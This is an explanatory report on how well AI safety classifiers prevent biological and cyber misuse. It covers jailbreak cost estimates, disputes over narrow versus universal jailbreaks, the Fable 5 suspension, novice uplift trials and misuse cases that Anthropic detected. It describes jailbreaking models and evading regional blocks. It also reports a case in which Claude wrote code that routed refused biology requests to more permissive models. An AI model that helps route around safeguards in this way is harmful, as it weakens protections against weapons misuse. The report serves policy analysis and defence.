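For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested cost $58.

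FAR.AI's comparison is the best evidence so far that strong classifiers make a practical difference, because one outside group attacked every model under the same conditions. But the $14,000 is a limit on what FAR.AI tested, and is less than a third of Anthropic's top bounty. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and assumed an attacker who puts in little effort. For some of the models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

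### Can narrow jailbreaks add up?

Testers disagree on what makes a jailbreak universal. Anthropic's public challenge required answers to every question, its safeguards report refers to the majority of questions, and FAR.AI requires answers to more than three quarters. The public challenge had eight questions, so FAR.AI's threshold would have been seven. Four entrants got answers to all eight, and two more failed only on the last, so six would have met that threshold, leaving aside whether each used one method throughout.

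Having a universal jailbreak may matter less than Anthropic assumed when it argued that an attacker with dozens of questions would need one. The two winners who combined individual jailbreaks got all eight answers. A universal jailbreak also did not remove the work of adapting to new questions. Even participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three hours of active effort to answer the eighth.

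At fifty hours for eight questions, or a little over six hours each, a patient attacker would need roughly 250 hours for 40 questions. At three hours each, the same questions would take 120 hours. Over a 90-day project, that works out to between 80 minutes and about three hours a day. A skilled and determined person could manage that, though it would be a serious burden.

The estimate is probably too low for the people Anthropic was most worried about. The challenge winners were skilled jailbreakers with an automatic grader to help them. A novice in biology would have no grader and might not recognise a wrong answer. Over three months, Anthropic would also have many chances to notice the attempts and retrain the classifiers. Even if a system has no universal jailbreak, an attacker could still get a great deal of information from it by using many narrow ones, but whether this takes little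 enough effort to be useful depends on the attacker's skill and on how well the monitoring works.

Anthropic has since accepted part of this point for cybersecurity. In July 2026 it published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, on which breadth is only one of four factors. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic would raise the rating if several jailbreaks "link together" to create a materially worse risk, or if a narrow one produced a single very dangerous result. The draft still gives a reason to care about breadth, which is that a broad jailbreak is more likely to cover every step of an attack that has several. This reasoning applies well to biology.

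The companies working on the scale also hope to agree on a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Some alarming results come from tests that require much less for an attack to count as a success. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from a fact in an encyclopedia to a working protocol. Anthropic's classifiers were never meant to withhold encyclopedia facts, so getting those would not show that the classifiers had failed.

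The article's headline also gives a success rate of 88%, which appears to come from *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a broader study that Cisco published in May. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the study found a rate of 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations of several turns. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were 11.2% and 16.2%. The harmful content in the study included profanity, which a biological classifier should ignore, as well as hate speech and specialised advice, so none of these percentages measures help with weapons.

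### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline because of a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. The case concerned cybersecurity rather than biology, but it showed that a developer and a government could disagree about whether a jailbreak has to be universal to matter.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

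The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified a 2018 export-control law as the order's most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department had regularly used that law to send private letters restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, but had never issued an order this broad.

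The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to such jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

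Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

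Others doubted that the Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Ma (2026) reported in *'It's not a jailbreak'* that Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had seen the findings and described them as the sort of help that defenders need.

Anthropic published its best evidence later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and the government's reaction looks disproportionate. This supports Anthropic's position on this jailbreak, but it doesn't show that narrow jailbreaks are generally harmless. Anthropic's argument also uses a more lenient comparison than the 2023 baseline it had adopted for biological weapons.

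Anthropic said it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, whereas a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then minor. The distinction is useful, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of where the margin ends.

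The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives in ordinary coding. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

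Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department said it lifted the controls because of the company's commitments, and reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

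The order may also have made red-teaming harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. That would hurt biological safeguards, because government testers have found many of the weaknesses that developers later fixed.

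## Whether blocking a chatbot makes a biological attack less likely

A classifier can make an attack less likely only if the model would have substantially helped the attacker and equally good help isn't available elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1% chance of making a working weapon with the internet alone, 3% with an unguarded Claude and 2.5% with the best unguarded rival. Perfect classifiers on Claude would cut the group's chance only from 3% to 2.5%, because the group could switch to the rival. If there were no rival, but an unguarded Claude raised the chance only to 1.1%, the classifiers would lower it by just 0.1 percentage points.

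### Anthropic's trial with 24 novices

Anthropic published a small uplift trial with its case for releasing Opus 4. Participants were 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no biology experience, who had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

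The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups. Anthropic gave the jailbreak group three days instead of two because of technical problems, but that group still did no better than the internet group. The result suggests that an unguarded model was a real help with planning, and that much of this help disappeared when people had to use this particular jailbreak.

The second finding is less certain. With eight people in each group, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average member of one group above roughly 93% of the other. A jailbreak that gave moderate help could therefore easily have appeared to give none. The helpful-only group's advantage is more certain because it was large enough to detect even with so few people.

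Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak weakens a model this much, and the successful jailbreaks in its public challenge preserved most of the detail in the model's answers. The trial also required participants only to write a plan, not to carry it out.

### Planning trials and laboratory trials

Other trials also found large effects on work that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those who could use several language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts working without AI. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all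 the help the models could give.

Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so this result mostly applies to models without the ASL-3 protections. The sample was also small in places, with only ten people from non-scientific backgrounds doing the written and multiple-choice tasks.

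The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus compared with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that laboratory work has since shown that model-written protocols are workable, and that the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments.

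The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a much less alarming result. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

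This study comes close to testing what the classifiers on Opus 4 were meant to prevent. From the first day, participants could use Opus 4 and the leading models from Google and OpenAI, and none of the models had safety classifiers switched on. Even so, access did not make many novices competent.

The models may still have given some uplift. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would succeed, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but not with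 the fourfold gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks.

### What holds novices back

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues seemed to agree, as both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

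A later analysis of the same trial found that bad advice had also contributed heavily to participants' failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and notebooks for one step, choosing the right DNA pieces, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the language-model group with the right choice. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

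The higher figure may overstate the ability of novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that novices were held back by a lack of manual skill. A better chatbot might not remove that barrier, but developers work to eliminate wrong answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

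Their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience is not a reliable barrier.

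The laboratory trial is some evidence against them. Its participants had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but about 94% did not complete the core tasks. An attacker would also have to acquire materials and set up a laboratory. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and would probably be more motivated than a paid volunteer.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused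 outbreak. Both results are judgements rather than measurements, but the second implies that even large uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller factor.

An attacker also needs materials. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check the sequences and the customers. This would hinder an attacker whether the advice came from Claude, a rival or a textbook, so it could do more than the safeguards on any one chatbot. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading such screening, and people who already have samples of a pathogen may have less need to order DNA. If AI can help attackers evade screening, safeguards on the strongest models also make screening harder to evade.

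*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND that proposed nine complementary measures, including restricting access to dangerous information and materials, detecting misuse early, and strengthening public health so that attackers have less to gain. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but argued for layers of protection that reinforce one another.

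### Five cases involving trained scientists

The trials and Anthropic's 2025 threat model both concern novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), however, describes five cases in which practicing scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons, though Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm.

The classifiers worked in one case in May 2026, when they blocked every exchange in which someone asked for help with a grant application for making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was planned at a military research institute. Only a further investigation revealed that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service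 that kept no record of their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic says all of this took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. If that is right, the classifiers did not end the research but did reduce the quality of the help, and a count of blocked requests would not include that benefit.

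The classifiers did little or nothing in the other three cases. A customer of another reseller spent about an hour using Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Two researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, largely without interruption, and described their projects mostly as work on new medicines. Anthropic found this activity by investigating accounts, and banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. It says the classifiers let the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

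| Research | Did the classifiers block it? | What else Anthropic learned from investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Yes | A platform with dozens of users that evaded regional blocks |
| Bird flu | Not on the weaker models used | Weeks of planning, with mostly clerical help from Claude |
| Poxviruses | No | A reseller with more than a dozen customers |
| Venom peptides | Largely not | Links to a state-supported programme |
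| Toxin redesign | Largely not | Instructions to keep progress reports vague |

Anthropic concluded from these cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and that advanced biological abilities can safely be offered only to vetted users. This is a considerable change from 2025, when the argument for release relied mainly on classifiers. It also fits Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5, a newer model, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that AI agents let more people use specialised biological design tools and let experts test far more designs.

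The cases are not evidence of a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), for *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from them whether or how the research was connected to one. He pointed out that all the pathogens were existing public health threats and that armies fund research on infectious disease to protect their own troops. The secrecy could indicate a weapons programme, but it could equally come from scientists who wanted the best tools and lived in a country where they weren't available.

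The cases are also weak evidence about novices. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a novice who gives up after a refusal leaves little for an investigator to find. The absence of novices from the report could mean that the classifiers deter them, that very few try, or that Anthropic has not spotted them.

### Going to another model

The chikungunya case shows that users do look for substitutes. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the bans, the developer changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and tested that these requests did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not reveal which competitor's model received the chikungunya request or whether it answered.

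An attacker who can choose between models will use the least protected one that is capable enough, so other companies' safeguards matter as much as Anthropic's. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes Google's framework, which sets formal capability thresholds and safeguards for models that reach them. It also reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests about biological weapons.

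A 98% refusal rate can overstate how well a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each request had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who sent 50 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Refusals are not independent, and getting one answer does not mean someone can build a weapon. But a person who keeps rewording the same question may have a much better than 2% chance of eventually getting an answer.

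In FAR.AI's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were far cheaper to jailbreak than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker with a small budget could get past whatever safeguards xAI had applied. Critics also object that companies are free to choose how much protection to provide. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the five cases, but said that no US policy required developers to evaluate their models for such risks.

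One developer's poor safeguards do not excuse the others from having their own. If every developer reasoned that a rival's poor safeguards made its own pointless, none would have any. The benefit of protecting one model may be small today and grow as other developers follow. However, this argument works only for companies that keep control of their models, and the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of theirs. Anyone who downloads those weights can run the model without any classifier that the developer uses on its own services.

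### Open-weight models

People who run a model on their own computers don't need a jailbreak, because they can train it to stop refusing for a small fraction of what it cost to build. The American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm, and presents this as a leading result among open-weight models. These refusals only restrict people who use the model without modifying it.

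The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones in general ability, but how far behind they are in biology is less certain. Reflection AI compared its model Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in an uplift trial with 20 participants, and concluded that neither offers material uplift in biology. If so, both are far behind Claude Fable 5, judging by Anthropic's own tests of that model. But Reflection AI's trial was even smaller than Anthropic's, and the company was assessing its own product.

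The result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's caution about Opus 4. That model was 18 months old when Beam appeared, so an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier should have overtaken it in general ability. If Kimi K3 gives no material uplift, either open-weight models lag further in biology than in other subjects, or Opus 4 was less useful to novices than Anthropic feared. Alternatively, the trial may have been too small to detect the uplift.

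Sceptics conclude that classifiers on closed models are pointless, because an attacker can download an equivalent model and use it in private while vaccine researchers put up with the false positives. For a model of Opus 4's ability, this argument is probably strong by now, unless open-weight models really are unusually weak in biology. It is much less convincing for Fable 5, because an attacker would need a substitute about as good as the original. In the example with invented numbers, blocking Claude would keep most of its benefit if an open-weight model raised the group's chance of success only from 1% to 1.5%.

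The lead is temporary, though. If open-weight models match today's closed models in nine months, classifiers on the closed models delay access to their help by about nine months. Each new closed model creates another lead to protect, but the help available from models anyone can download keeps improving, and Anthropic's classifiers cannot reverse that. The delay is worth having if governments and companies use it to introduce DNA screening, better outbreak detection and the other defences that RAND proposes, but otherwise it mostly postpones the problem.

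Closed models also let the developer see what users are doing. Anthropic learned about the poxvirus and toxin research even though its classifiers had let most of it through. If the same researchers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company could have noticed.

Filtering the training data might protect open-weight models themselves. If a developer leaves the most dangerous biology out of the data, the model will have less of it to reveal, even after somebody has removed its refusals. Guerra's proposal for tiered access to the most sensitive biological datasets would support this by keeping such data away from anyone who wanted to train a model on it. But filtering could make a model worse at legitimate biology, and a skilled user could supply the missing material through further training or by giving the model documents to read. A novice would still need more knowledge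 to do that than to switch off a classifier. The developer has to filter the data before release, because it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.
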